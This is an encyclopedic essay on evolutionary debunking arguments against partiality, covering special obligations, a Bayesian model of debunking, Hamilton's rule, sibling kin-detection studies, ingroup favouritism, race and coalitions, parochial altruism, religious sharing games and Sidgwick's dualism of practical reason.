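# Evolutionary debunking of partiality and the defence of special obligations

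## What partiality, special obligations and debunking arguments are

Partiality means giving some people more weight, care or help than others because of a tie to oneself. Parents spend money on their own children that could do more good elsewhere, voters put compatriots ahead of foreigners, and congregations collect for their own members first. Most people think much of this is right, and philosophers have argued since antiquity about what, if anything, makes it so. A newer dispute is about whether the strong feeling that one owes more to one's own is good evidence that one does. Evolution may have biased people towards relatives, through kin selection, and towards their own side, through what psychologists call coalitional psychology. If it did, that feeling may be a poor guide to people's actual obligations.

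Most of the difficulty appears in a case where a person has enough money to pay for only one of two patients' medical treatments. One patient has a tie to the payer. The other is a stranger who needs the treatment somewhat more and would benefit somewhat more from it. Neither patient can find the money elsewhere, and the payer has promised nothing to either. The first patient could be the payer's own child, a compatriot the payer has never met, a fellow member of the payer's religion, or someone of the same race. Only the tie changes between these versions. Many people would readily pay for the child, would hesitate over the compatriot and the fellow believer, and would find it ugly to choose a patient by race. A defender of partiality has to explain which ties justify favouring someone, and a critic has to explain why the child seems so different.

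### Special obligations and associative duties

A special obligation is a duty that a person has to some people but not to everyone, whereas a natural duty is one that everyone has to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* illustrates the difference with two examples. Anyone in a bar who knows that a neighbour's drink is poisoned must warn her, simply because she is a person. But only someone who promised to remind a friend that she has given up alcohol for Lent has a duty to do so, and that duty would not exist without the promise.

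An associative duty is a special obligation that arises from a relationship or membership rather than from a promise or contract. The payer in the treatment case has promised nothing, so anything extra they owe the close patient is presumably an associative duty. In *The Ethics of Partiality*, Lange lists children, parents, siblings, spouses, friends, colleagues, compatriots and even members of one's own species as people to whom one might have such duties. Race is not on the list, but Lange counts group membership as a possible source of these duties, alongside love and shared history, and the definition alone does not exclude race. Any reason to exclude it has to come from an account of why ties matter. Philosophers disagree about whether ties matter because of the relationship itself, the projects that shape one's life, or the value of the individual one loves.

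Some apparent special obligations are only derivative. A consequentialist, who judges acts wholly by how good their results are, can find plenty of reasons to look after friends and family first. People know what their friends and family need, are usually well placed to help them, and would hurt them more by neglect than a stranger would. But these reasons depend on circumstances. If the choice is between x units of good for a friend and x+1 for a stranger, with no bad effects on the friendship or on anything else in the long run, the consequentialist must pick the stranger. Someone who believes in genuine special obligations thinks that the friendship itself gives a reason to help. This reason is agent-relative, meaning that its full statement refers back to the person who has it: I should help her because she is *my* friend. A richer bystander might be better able to help and still lack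 that reason.

### Permission to favour and duty to favour

The claim that the payer *may* choose the child is easily confused with the claim that the payer *must*. Both support paying for the child, and they have different implications only when the payer decides to help the stranger instead. If favouring the child was merely permissible, the payer has been generous and has done nothing wrong, but if it was a duty, the payer has wronged the child, who has grounds for complaint.

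Lange distinguishes between rejecting partiality altogether, accepting only permissions, accepting only duties, and accepting both, and thinks that most people accept both. A person can take different positions on different ties. For example, someone might hold that parents have a duty to choose their child, that believers have a permission to choose a fellow believer, and that nobody has either a duty or a permission when the only tie is race.

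Associative duties are also stronger than the general duty to help. They can take precedence even when the other person's need is more urgent, so a man who can help only his sister or a stranger may have to help his sister although she needs it less. They can also demand greater sacrifice, so a parent might have to risk death to pull their drowning child from a river even if a passer-by would not have to. Lange describes these duties as presumptively decisive, which means that other considerations can outweigh them. If the stranger would die without treatment and the child had a mild rash, few people would defend choosing the child. In the treatment case, the stranger needs it only "somewhat more", so that the tie could plausibly justify choosing the child.

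### Impartial acts and impartial rules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) starts from Bernard Gert's formal definition, on which a person is impartial towards a group in some respect if and only if which members gain or lose makes no difference to what the person does in that respect. So a mother can be impartial between her five children while favouring all five over other people's children. Tossing a coin between the child and the stranger would also be impartial in this sense, even though it ignores the stranger's greater need for the treatment. Moral philosophers usually mean the more demanding requirement of giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever's they are.

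The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick gave the classic statement of that idea. He held it self-evident that one individual's good matters no more than another's from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", which is the principle of universal benevolence. He added that a rational being is bound to aim at the good generally and not merely at some part of it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel accepts the principle but questions the addition. The payer could do the same, agreeing that the stranger's recovery matters just as much from a detached standpoint but asking whether that standpoint should determine what to do with the money.

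In 1793 William Godwin imagined a fire from which one could rescue either Archbishop Fénelon, whose writings would benefit thousands, or a chambermaid. Godwin chose the archbishop, even if the chambermaid were one's own wife or mother, and asked what "magic" in the pronoun "my" could overturn that verdict.

Godwin applies impartiality directly to a single act. Brad Hooker, a contemporary rule consequentialist, points out that it can also enter in the even-handed application of rules or in the choice of the rules themselves. The last possibility makes a large difference to the treatment case, because an impartial judge who counted every child's interests equally might still choose a rule that parents look after their own. A parent who followed that rule would favour one child for reasons that an impartial judge could accept. Hooker defends a theory of this kind, with an impartial principle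 at the foundation and a lot of room for partiality in the rules it selects. As a result, many "partialists" and "impartialists" agree that the parent should pay for the child, and their dispute is often about whether that answer needs an impartial justification.

### The debunking argument

Both sides appeal to judgments about cases, and most people on each side handle those judgments using the method John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the mutual adjustment of principles and considered judgments in the light of argument and theory. If I accept that lying is always wrong and then come across a lie that seems fine, I can revise the principle or give up the judgment, and I keep adjusting until the two fit. Someone who accepts universal benevolence and also thinks that the payer should choose the child has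 to make the same kind of adjustment.

The method starts from considered judgments, and a debunking argument challenges them by arguing that a belief loses its justification because of how it was caused. Bourget and Mendelovici (2023) give an example in *Debunking Debunking*. Carlos hears that Bob got an A in Alice's class and concludes that Bob is a good student. Carlos then learns that Alice gives everybody an A. Bob may still be an excellent student, but Carlos no longer has a reason to think so.

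Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form. Applied to partiality, it runs as follows.

1. *Causal premise.* People judge that they owe more to those close to them because evolved dispositions to favour kin and allies lead them to judge so.
2. *Epistemic premise.* Those dispositions are an off-track process: they would produce the judgment whether or not it were true.
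3. *Conclusion.* So people are not justified in believing, on the strength of that judgment, that they owe more to those close to them.

A doting mother's fondness for her son is an everyday example of an off-track process. She admires whatever he does, and would have admired the opposite just as much. Once she notices this, she has to stop treating her admiration as evidence of his merits.

The causal premise requires that an off-track process explain the judgment so fully that it leaves no role for any process that tracks the truth. Showing that some of the judgment's causes have nothing to do with truth is not enough, because the same holds for most beliefs. Kahane remarks that there might have been no theory of relativity had Einstein been a better musician, and this is no objection to the theory. But the debunker doesn't need to establish one exact evolutionary history, only that some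 history of the right general kind is likely. Even random genetic drift would suffice, since it has no more connection with moral truth than selection has.

Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, doubt that sweeping arguments of this type can satisfy both premises. They argue that the suspect factor either is not a main basis of the beliefs in question or does not make those beliefs unjustified. In the treatment case, a debunker must therefore show that evolved bias drives the judgment about the child and that this bias is insensitive to what parents owe. The epistemic premise also assumes that there is a moral truth independent of people's attitudes. Someone who thinks that values ultimately come from human concerns can reject the argument on that ground.

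Even if both premises hold, the conclusion is narrower than people often take it to be. Korman (2019) stresses in *Debunking arguments* that an argument of this form cannot by itself establish that the beliefs are inaccurate. They might be correct by luck. It also doesn't follow that the payer should choose the stranger, because losing one's reason to believe something doesn't provide a reason to believe the opposite. And a belief with a bad origin may have other support. Bourget and Mendelovici imagine Wilma, who has an innate and unshakeable belief that parents must care for their children. She learns that natural selection produced this belief independently of moral truth. But she has also come across a strong philosophical argument for the same belief, and what she learned about its origin doesn't weaken that argument.

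### Putting numbers on it

Debunking can also come in degrees, and a little probability theory shows how. Yeo, in *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, treats a moral intuition like a medical test. What matters is how often the test comes up positive when the disease is present, compared with how often it does so when the disease is absent. Let *h* be the claim that the payer owes more to the child than to the stranger, and let *J* be the fact that one judges so. Then

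P(*h* | *J*) / P(not-*h* | *J*) = [P(*J* | *h*) / P(*J* | not-*h*)] × [P(*h*) / P(not-*h*)]

The left side is the odds on *h* after taking the judgment into account. The last term is the odds beforehand, and the middle term is the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the judgment as evidence.

If someone starts with a confidence of 0.5 in *h*, the odds are even. If evolved parental feeling would make people judge in the child's favour with probability 0.9 whether or not *h* were true, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1, and confidence stays at 0.5. If the judgment instead tracks the truth weakly, so that people would make it with probability 0.9 if *h* were true and 0.6 if it were false, the ratio is 1.5. The odds become three to two, and confidence rises slightly, to 0.6.

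The table sets these two results beside four that Yeo works out, all from a starting point of 0.5.

| Kind of judgment | Probability if *h* is true | Probability if *h* is false | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in *h* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good indicator | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Often absent when *h* is true | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Often present when *h* is false | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.64 |
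| Weakly tracking | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Equally likely either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Likelier when *h* is false | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.27 |

The second and third rows each change one of the original figures by 0.4, but the change in the third weakens the evidence far more. Yeo proves that when an intuition has been taken as evidence for a claim, raising its rate of false positives always weakens that evidence more than lowering its rate of true positives by the same amount. This helps the debunker of partiality, who objects that parents would feel this way about their children whether or not the claim were true.

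The starting level of confidence also matters. With a ratio of 1, someone who began at 0.8 stays at 0.8, because the argument removes only the support that the judgment had added. Simply asserting a high starting figure does little to help a defender of special obligations, since the debunker has no reason to accept it. But a person who reached the same view by argument, without giving the intuition any weight, does not have to lower their confidence when the intuition is debunked.

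This is one of several models of debunking. Bourget and Mendelovici also use probabilities, but they count a justification as debunked only when one learns that it is no likelier to hold if the belief is true than if the belief is false. By that test a ratio of 1 debunks and a ratio of 1.5 does not, whereas Yeo would count 1.5 as weak evidence. Other philosophers don't use probabilities. Explanationists ask whether the facts that explain a belief are suitably connected to what the belief is about. Defenders of modal accounts ask whether one would still have held the belief if it had been false, or could easily have been mistaken. That question is hard to apply in ethics, because many philosophers think that basic moral truths, like those of arithmetic, could not have been otherwise. If so, there is no possible situation in which parents falsely believe that they owe their children something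 special. Yeo's answer is to treat the probabilities as degrees of reasonable confidence. A person can be unsure of a necessary truth, in morals as in mathematics, and still ask how strongly a feeling of certainty supports it.

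## Where favouritism toward kin and groups comes from

A debunker tracing people's partial judgments to evolution will need more than one mechanism to cover every version of the treatment case. Biologists have a well-tested theory of why animals help their relatives, but it does little to explain why people favour compatriots or fellow believers. Researchers have looked to alliances, war and religion to explain those ties.

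### Hamilton's rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* defines behaviour as altruistic when it increases other organisms' expected number of offspring and reduces the actor's own. Motives are irrelevant to this definition, and a sterile worker ant counts as an extreme altruist. Natural selection ought to eliminate such behaviour, because altruists leave fewer offspring than the selfish animals they help.

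In *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, the British biologist W. D. Hamilton (1963) argued that a gene for altruism can spread if its bearers help their relatives, because a relative is more likely than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. Parental care was already fairly easy to explain, since offspring count directly towards a parent's reproductive success. Hamilton extended the reasoning to siblings and more distant kin.

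Texas Tech University's *General rule for the evolution of altruism* derives the rule by comparing how many offspring altruists and non-altruists have on average. Let *w₀* be the number that either type would have without any altruism, *b* the benefit of an altruistic act to the recipient, and *c* its cost to the altruist. Let *pₐ* be the average amount of help that altruists receive, and *pₛ* the average amount that selfish individuals receive. Then

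offspring of altruists = *w₀* + *b* *pₐ* − *c*

offspring of selfish individuals = *w₀* + *b* *pₛ*

Altruists do better, and the gene spreads, when *b*(*pₐ* − *pₛ*) > *c*. If altruists help at random, both types receive the same amount, the left side is zero and altruism dies out. If they help relatives, altruists receive more, because their relatives tend to be altruists too. For a rare gene, *pₛ* is close to zero, and *pₐ* is close to the probability that a relative of an altruist has inherited a copy of the gene from the same ancestor. This probability is their relatedness, *r*, and the condition becomes Hamilton's rule:

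*rb* > *c*

Suppose a woman carries one copy of a rare gene. The chance that it came from her mother is 1/2, and the chance that her mother also passed it to her brother is 1/2, so the chance that they share it through their mother is 1/4. The chance through their father is also 1/4, so *r* for full siblings is 1/2. For a first cousin to share the gene, it must have come from the woman's parent on that side of the family (1/2), that parent's sibling must carry it too (1/2), and the sibling must have passed it on (1/2), so *r* is 1/8. If the woman loses the equivalent of one child by helping and the recipient gains the equivalent of three, *rb* is 1.5 for her brother and 0.375 for her cousin. Her loss is 1, so selection favours helping the brother but not the cousin, who would have to gain the equivalent of more than eight children.

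The rule predicts conflict between relatives as well as help. A mother is equally related to her two sons, but each son is twice as closely related to himself as to his brother. Selection therefore favours sons who want more than the equal share that suits their mother. The philosophers Levy and Levy, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, point out that the rule can predict conflict even between parent and child, depending on the costs and benefits. They conclude that kin selection alone doesn't explain why people think their relatives' interests matter.

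Biologists still argue about how general the rule is. The derivation above assumes that each act of help adds a fixed amount to the recipient's offspring, whatever anyone else does. That assumption fails if, for example, two helpers together can drive off a predator that neither could drive off alone. The economist Matthijs van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, derives a family of rules. The classical one is correct when the effects of helping are linear and independent, and other rules add terms for cases where they are not. The difference matters when calculating an exact threshold, but it gives little reason to doubt that kinship affects the evolution of altruism. A reviewer whose comments appear with the paper remarks that everyone generally agrees that relatedness can be "a game changer".

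### How people recognise their siblings

Selection for helping kin does not require animals to know who their kin are. A bird that feeds whatever is in its nest will usually feed its own chicks, and cuckoos take advantage of this. Humans who live among relatives and non-relatives cannot observe genes directly, so they need some other way to tell the two apart.

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, proposed that people unconsciously estimate relatedness from two cues that would have been reliable among ancestral foragers. The first, which they call maternal perinatal association, is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn, who is almost certainly a sibling. Only the older child in a pair can see this, so the younger would have to rely on a weaker cue, the number of years the two live together while growing up. The researchers predicted that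 years together would matter a lot when the maternal cue was missing and hardly at all when it was present.

They tested this by giving questionnaires to more than 600 people, mostly students. Some reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to give that sibling a kidney. Others rated their disgust at the idea of sexual contact with a sibling, or ranked how wrong it would be for a brother and sister they did not know to have sex or marry. The questionnaires covered sex because a kin detector should also help people avoid inbreeding. If one estimate of relatedness controls both altruism and sexual aversion, the same cues should predict both.

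The results fitted the prediction well. In the 185 sibling pairs where the participant had not seen their mother caring for the newborn sibling, years of living together correlated with altruism at 0.41. In the 102 pairs where they had, the correlation was only 0.05. These participants were generous to the sibling however long they had lived together, while the others took roughly 14 to 18 years of living together to reach the same level. Moral judgments about sibling incest showed a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.38 and −0.01, but with 47 and 27 people in the two groups, the interaction was not statistically significant.

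Lieberman and colleagues also tested other explanations. Years with a sibling did not predict generosity to anyone outside the pair, which counts against the idea that stable families both keep children together for longer and make them more generous. People also do not seem simply to help those they believe to be their relatives, because years together predicted most of the outcomes better than those beliefs did, and still predicted altruism towards siblings whom people knew to be adopted or step-siblings.

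Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016), in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, repeated the altruism test in California (twice), Hawaii, Belgium, Argentina and a village on the Caribbean island of Dominica. The villagers said how willing they would be to nurse a sick sibling, give the sibling half their earnings from the study, or serve some of the sibling's jail time. In five of the six samples, years together predicted altruism when the maternal cue was absent, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.63, but did not significantly predict it when the cue was present. The Argentinian result was in the same direction but just short of significance. Participants there answered a single question about willingness to help, and their average answer was 8.57 out of 9, so there was little variation to predict. Seeing one's father with the newborn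 made no detectable difference.

These replications are good evidence but not fully independent. Lieberman was an author of both papers, and the first Californian sample has the same average age, to two decimal places, and almost as many sibling pairs as the 2007 sample, so it may consist largely of the same students. The studies are also correlational. Living together for years is a cue to kinship, but it also involves shared meals and fights, so someone who thinks that a common history creates special bonds would also expect those years to matter. They would find it harder to explain why the years stop mattering for people who saw their mother with the baby. The title of *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* (2020) summarises a related result from families with full, half and step-siblings as "Co-residence Is More Influential Than Genetic Relatedness".

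All this research is about siblings, whereas the standard treatment case is about a child. Parents' favouritism toward their children is easier to explain, because caring for offspring is common among animals and directly raises a parent's reproductive success. Natural selection very probably plays a large part in producing the payer's feelings for the child, whatever else contributes to them.

### Favouring an arbitrary group

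Compatriots who have never met share no mother or childhood home, and their relatedness is far too low for Hamilton's rule to explain why they would make sacrifices for each other. But even a slight tie can lead people to favour a group, as Henri Tajfel and colleagues showed with schoolboys in Bristol in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971). In one experiment, the boys looked at paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The researchers then put each boy in a group at random, but told him it was the group that preferred Klee or the one that preferred Kandinsky. Each boy then divided money between two others, never himself, knowing only their code numbers and groups.

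Most boys favoured their own group. More surprisingly, many accepted fewer points for their own group in order to beat the other. One set of options ran from 7 points for a boy in the chooser's own group and 1 for a boy in the other group, up to 19 and 25. The last option gave the most points to the boy in the chooser's group and the most to the two boys together, but it left the other group's boy ahead. Many choices fell well short of that option. Psychologists now call groups like these, with no history, no contact between members and no conflict, "minimal groups".

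People do favour their own group, but only modestly. In *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (2014), Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined many experiments in which people could give something up to help others. On average, people cooperated 0.32 standard deviations more with in-group members than with outsiders. If the scores are normally distributed, a random choice about an in-group member is more generous than one about an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no favouritism.

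Balliet and colleagues also found that the effect was larger when the players depended on one another. It was only 0.19 when one person divided money and the recipient could do nothing in return, but 0.42 when the outcome depended on what both did. It was also larger when both players knew that they shared a group than when only one knew. People therefore seem to expect help from their own group, and to give more when a reputation for helping could benefit them. Love of the group for its own sake probably explains less, since it would matter just as much when nobody could return the favour. The researchers also found that the discrimination came mainly from extra cooperation with insiders, not from a wish to harm outsiders.

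### Alliances and race

If an evolved coalitional psychology lies behind this favouritism, it should respond to signs of who is currently cooperating with whom. Race is a useful test because earlier studies had suggested that people notice a stranger's race automatically, as they do sex and age. But Robert Kurzban, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, quoted in Scientific American, observed that ancestral hunter-gatherers travelled on foot and would rarely have moved home by more than 40 miles. Such people would hardly ever have met anyone of another race, so natural selection had no opportunity to produce a mechanism for noticing race.

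Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001), in *Can race be erased?*, suggested instead that people pay attention to race where it happens to predict alliances. Participants saw photographs of eight men from two rival basketball teams, each with two white and two black members, and read 24 sentences from an argument between them. They then had to remember who had said what. Someone who sorts the speakers by race will more often confuse two men of the same race than two men of different races. The race score is the number of same-race mistakes minus the number of different-race mistakes, corrected for how many wrong answers of each type were available, so a score of zero means that race made no difference.

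In one condition, all eight men wore shirts of the same colour, so only their words revealed which team they were on. In the other, the teams wore different colours, and the team score in the first experiment rose from 0.90 to 4.62 while the race score fell.

In *Can race really be erased?*, Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel (2014) repeated the experiment with 463 people after registering their predictions and analysis. They also gathered the results of the earlier attempts, including one by Johnson and Cesario that found no significant effect. All four comparisons point in the same direction.

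| Experiment | Participants | Race score, same shirts | Race score, team shirts | Reduction in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzban and colleagues, first pair | 107 | 2.30 | 1.40 | 0.37 |
| Kurzban and colleagues, second pair | 103 | 1.86 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Johnson and Cesario | 175 | 1.84 | 1.44 | 0.16 |
| Voorspoels and colleagues | 463 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 0.19 |

"Erased" overstates the drop in the race score. The second experiment came close to eliminating the score, but in the largest study it stayed well above zero. When Voorspoels and colleagues combined all the results, they estimated a reduction of 0.25 standard deviations. The increase in attention to teams was much larger, at 0.91 standard deviations.

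Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014), in *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, replaced the rival basketball teams with peaceful cooperation and got the same kind of effect, so the effect does not require a common enemy. In some of their studies, the speakers belonged to charity groups and all wore grey, so only their behaviour showed who belonged with whom. Signs of cooperation made people sort the speakers less by race, sometimes not at all, but had no effect on sorting by sex. If the task had just distracted people, it should have reduced both kinds of sorting.

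None of these experiments measured help, and people can notice someone's race without favouring them for it. The experiments support the narrower claim that people can quickly come to pay less attention to race when it no longer indicates who is on whose side. They do not support a defence of racial favouritism as an evolved attachment to one's own race.

### Altruism and hostility to outsiders

None of this explains how a willingness to make sacrifices for one's group could have evolved. Darwin suggested that tribes whose members were willing to die for one another defeated other tribes. The standard objection is that selfish members of a brave tribe benefit from its victories without taking the risks, have more children than their braver companions, and eventually outnumber them.

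In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles built a model in which war is frequent and deadly enough to overcome this problem. Each individual is either altruistic or selfish, and either tolerant or parochial, meaning hostile to outsiders. Altruists help their group at a loss to themselves. Tolerant people benefit from peaceful exchange with other groups, and parochial people miss out on those benefits. Only people who are both altruistic and parochial fight.

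Within any group, the fighters do worst. They make sacrifices to benefit others, miss out on trade and may die in battle. But hostile groups are more likely to go to war, the group with more fighters tends to win, and the winners' descendants replace the people the losing group has lost. In Choi and Bowles's simulations, neither altruism nor parochialism could survive without the other under the conditions they thought likely for early humans, but the two could spread together. The simulated populations spent most of their time in one of two states: selfish, tolerant and mostly peaceful, or altruistic, parochial and often at war.

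A simulation can show that something might have happened, but whether it did depends on how often early humans fought. Bowles estimated in 2009, from archaeological remains and studies of recent foragers, that war had caused about 14% of deaths. But in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands and Implications for the Origins of War* (2013), Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 killings in 21 foraging societies and found that most had a lone killer and that the motives were mainly personal, such as a quarrel over a woman. If early humans lived like that, war may have been too rare to have the effect the model requires.

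There is also disagreement about what kind of selection the model describes. Many biologists rejected group selection in the 1960s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, newer versions are mathematically equivalent to kin selection in most if not all cases, because in both, altruism spreads only when altruists tend to benefit other altruists. This equivalence makes the model less unorthodox than it looks, but it doesn't show that the wars the model requires took place. The experiments that Balliet and colleagues reviewed fit the model only partly, because they show people favouring insiders without much desire to hurt outsiders, although laboratory games played for small sums don't closely resemble raids.

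### Gods and distant believers

Religions can bind together people who live far apart and will never meet. Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues investigated how in *Moralistic gods, supernatural punishment and the expansion of human sociality* (2016), with 591 people from eight communities, including foragers in Tanzania and villagers in Vanuatu and Fiji. Each participant had 30 coins, two cups and a die with three sides of one colour and three of another. Before each roll, the player silently chose a cup. If one colour came up, the player was supposed to put a coin in the chosen cup, and otherwise in the other cup. Nobody could catch a player cheating because the choice was silent, but honest players would put an average of 15 coins in each cup, so the researchers could detect favouritism across many players.

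In one game, players put coins into two cups, one for themselves and one for a distant stranger of the same religion. In another, the first cup was for a local believer instead. In both games, the more people thought of their god as knowing what humans do and punishing them for it, the more coins they gave the distant stranger, and so the less they favoured themselves or their neighbours.

Martin Lang and colleagues extended the research to 2,228 people in *Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies* (2019), and added recipients from other religions. They again found that people who believed in more punitive and watchful gods showed less local favouritism and shared more with distant people who shared their religion. Allocations to people of other religions rose with belief in such gods at some sites but not at others, and the researchers suggest that hostility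 between the groups may explain the difference.

The researchers could not randomly assign religious beliefs, so something else about devout people or their communities could explain the results. Even so, these games make it hard to treat favouring fellow believers as simply another case of tribal instinct, because the beliefs associated with generosity to distant strangers came from particular religious traditions, which people learn. Religion also seems to extend concern to distant fellow believers, while possibly not extending it to people outside the religion. To explain the payer's preference for a fellow believer, a debunker will need to discuss the history of religions as much as natural selection.

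### Untestable histories and cultural learning

Some of these explanations are more open than others to the complaint that evolutionary psychologists tell untestable stories. Lieberman and colleagues relied on assumptions about ancestral life, but they used them to make a specific and fairly surprising prediction about living people, which could have proved false. Choi and Bowles's explanation depends much more heavily on how often groups fought tens of thousands of years ago, which researchers still dispute.

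Kahane replies that a debunker needs only some evolutionary history of the right kind, which helps when the details are missing. Levy and Levy object that this assumes such an explanation is available. A debunker can always retreat to the conditional claim that our beliefs about partiality would be unjustified if natural selection explained them. But that claim gives nobody a reason to doubt their actual beliefs until someone shows that natural selection does explain them.

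Levy and Levy think culture better explains people's moral beliefs, and they describe this as the mainstream view among scientists who study the subject. Attitudes to slavery, women's position in society and gay people have changed within centuries or even decades, which is far too quick for genetic evolution. Experiments on sharing and bargaining have also found large differences between many small-scale societies in what people offer and accept. Duke University's *How Cultural Norms Shape Childhood Development* describes similar evidence from more than 400 children aged 5 to 13 in the United States, Canada, Peru, Uganda and the Shuar communities of Ecuador. The researchers, including Dorsa Amir, compared the children's behaviour in situations involving fairness, trust, forgiveness and honesty with what children and adults in each community thought was right. They found that cooperation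 developed according to local norms.

This objection applies more strongly to group favouritism than to favouritism towards kin. The rapid changes that Levy and Levy cite mostly concern which people count as equals, not whether parents may put their children first. The sibling pattern appeared in a Dominican village as well as among Californian students. Sznycer and colleagues add that children could not easily learn from what adults tell them how much to favour each relative. The word "aunt" covers both a parent's sister and an uncle's wife, and a mother has an interest in teaching her children to value one another more than kin selection would lead them to.

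Culture and biology can also work together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* raises the possibility that evolved feelings helped shape "family first" customs, which then shaped people's judgments. A debunker could accept a large role for culture of this kind. A purely cultural explanation would be harder for the debunker to accept, because it would put the epistemic premise back in question. Levy and Levy argue that cultural learning is not obviously off-track, since people who learn from one another may pick up on consistency and evidence, as they do in science. But they don't show that this happens with moral beliefs, and communities have passed on many convenient falsehoods about outsiders.

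### From a motive to a moral belief

Levy and Levy's most damaging criticism, which would stand even if the histories were correct, is that Hamilton's rule explains *behaviour*, while the causal premise is about the judgment that one owes more to those close to oneself. Ants favour their sisters without believing that they have a duty to, and a gene that makes an animal feed its sister can spread whether the animal loves her, has an urge to feed her or has no feelings at all.

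Sharon Street, whose evolutionary argument is one of Levy and Levy's two main targets, is aware of this problem. On her view, selection gave people basic tendencies to see some things as called for, such as helping relatives, rather than complete moral judgments. These tendencies then greatly influenced the judgments people now make. Levy and Levy reply that she gives too few details for anyone to assess this. They ask what a judgment about helping relatives would add if an animal already helps its relatives.

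Critics also suspect Street of choosing examples that suit her argument. Believing that one has reason to promote a relative's interests would have been useful to one's genes. But many people also believe that racism is deplorable and that future generations matter, which would have been of little use. And hardly anyone believes that killing one's stepchildren is permissible, although that belief might have been quite advantageous. Street can answer that culture and reflection have overridden the basic tendencies in these cases, but then she needs a way to tell which beliefs they have overridden.

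The debunker of partiality has an easier task than Street, who wants to challenge objective moral truth in general. Someone like Peter Singer, who uses evolutionary science against partial intuitions, needs to explain only one family of beliefs, the one for which kin selection looks most relevant. His argument doesn't depend much on whether selection also explains beliefs about harm or promises. It is also quite plausible that strong concern for a child makes a parent more inclined to judge that the child has a special claim.

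But the kin-detection evidence shows only that this is plausible. The studies measured favours, willingness to donate a kidney, and disgust. The only moral judgments that Lieberman and colleagues recorded as an outcome were about incest, and those gave their weakest statistical result. No participant in either set of studies said what they *owed* a sibling. Researchers would have to show that the same cues affect people's judgments about obligation, and still do after people have reflected. Without this, a debunker using Yeo's formula has no measured figure for how often parents would judge in their child's favour if the judgment were false, so the 0.9 in the example was an assumption.

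Reflection could also be a separate cause of beliefs about special obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if there are moral truths and people can grasp some of them by thinking, the best explanation of a carefully considered judgment may be very different from that of an unreflective feeling. A mother might love her son because of natural selection but believe she has duties to him because she brought a helpless person into the world. A debunker will suspect that her reason is a rationalisation, and may be right, but the biology of maternal love cannot settle whether it is one.

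### Which explanations hold up

The mechanisms for kin have the best support of those above. Theory predicts that people will be disposed to care about their children and siblings, many other species show the same tendency, and there is decent evidence about which cues determine how much siblings care about each other. Evolution is, beyond reasonable doubt, an important cause of the *feeling* behind the payer's choice of the child. The evolutionary explanation of the considered belief that parents have special duties is a good hypothesis, but it still lacks direct evidence.

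Group favouritism is as easy to observe as kin favouritism but harder to explain. Experiments suggest that people readily sort others into sides and cooperate more with their own side when they expect something back. The evidence that war produced this tendency is much weaker. The religious games suggest that learned beliefs are an important influence, and much of the psychological importance of race appears to come from how it predicts alliances in a given society.

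A debunker should therefore treat preference for one's child and preference for one's country as products of different psychologies, not as stronger and weaker forms of the same instinct. Kin psychology attaches people to particular individuals, usually because they grew up together for many years or because one saw their mother caring for the other as a baby. The attachment can persist even when people know they aren't genetically related. Coalitional psychology attaches people to whoever seems to be on their side at the moment, and a change of shirt can alter who that is within minutes. Someone who grew up with an adopted brother may still feel that he is family after seeing the brother's birth certificate, whereas the boys in Bristol would presumably have switched sides if Tajfel had told them that he had mixed up the paintings.

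## The case that partial intuitions are not moral insight

In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Henry Sidgwick doubted that people know by intuition that they owe more to their own families. He thought careful reflection was enough to show that this belief is not a basic moral truth. He was writing almost ninety years before Hamilton explained why animals help their relatives, and later philosophers, above all Peter Singer, have added evolutionary biology to his argument.

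### Sidgwick's unresolved conflict

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, looked for moral principles as certain as the axioms of mathematics. He thought that an everyday rule such as "I ought to keep my promises" might well be true but needed further justification. The principles that seemed self-evident to him were much more abstract. One was prudence, which forbids preferring a smaller good now to a greater good later. Two others were that one person's good matters no more than another's from an impartial standpoint, and that a rational being should aim at the good generally. From these two he deduced the maxim of benevolence, which requires you to treat anyone else's good as mattering as much as your own, unless it is smaller or you are less able to know about it or bring it about. In the treatment case, the stranger would benefit more and the payer can help either patient, so the maxim favours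 the stranger.

Egoism also seemed rational to Sidgwick. An egoist who claims that their own happiness is good from the point of view of the universe has to admit that other people's happiness is good in the same way, but the egoist can decline to make that claim. Sidgwick called the difference between one person and another "real and fundamental", and he saw no way to prove that it shouldn't determine what a person ultimately aims at. That left him with two principles that often recommend the same acts but sometimes conflict. A God who rewarded virtue would remove the conflict, but Sidgwick had no intuition that such a being exists. Without such a God, he concluded, practical reason is "divided against itself" when the principles conflict, and non-rational impulses have to decide. Philosophers call this problem the dualism of practical reason.

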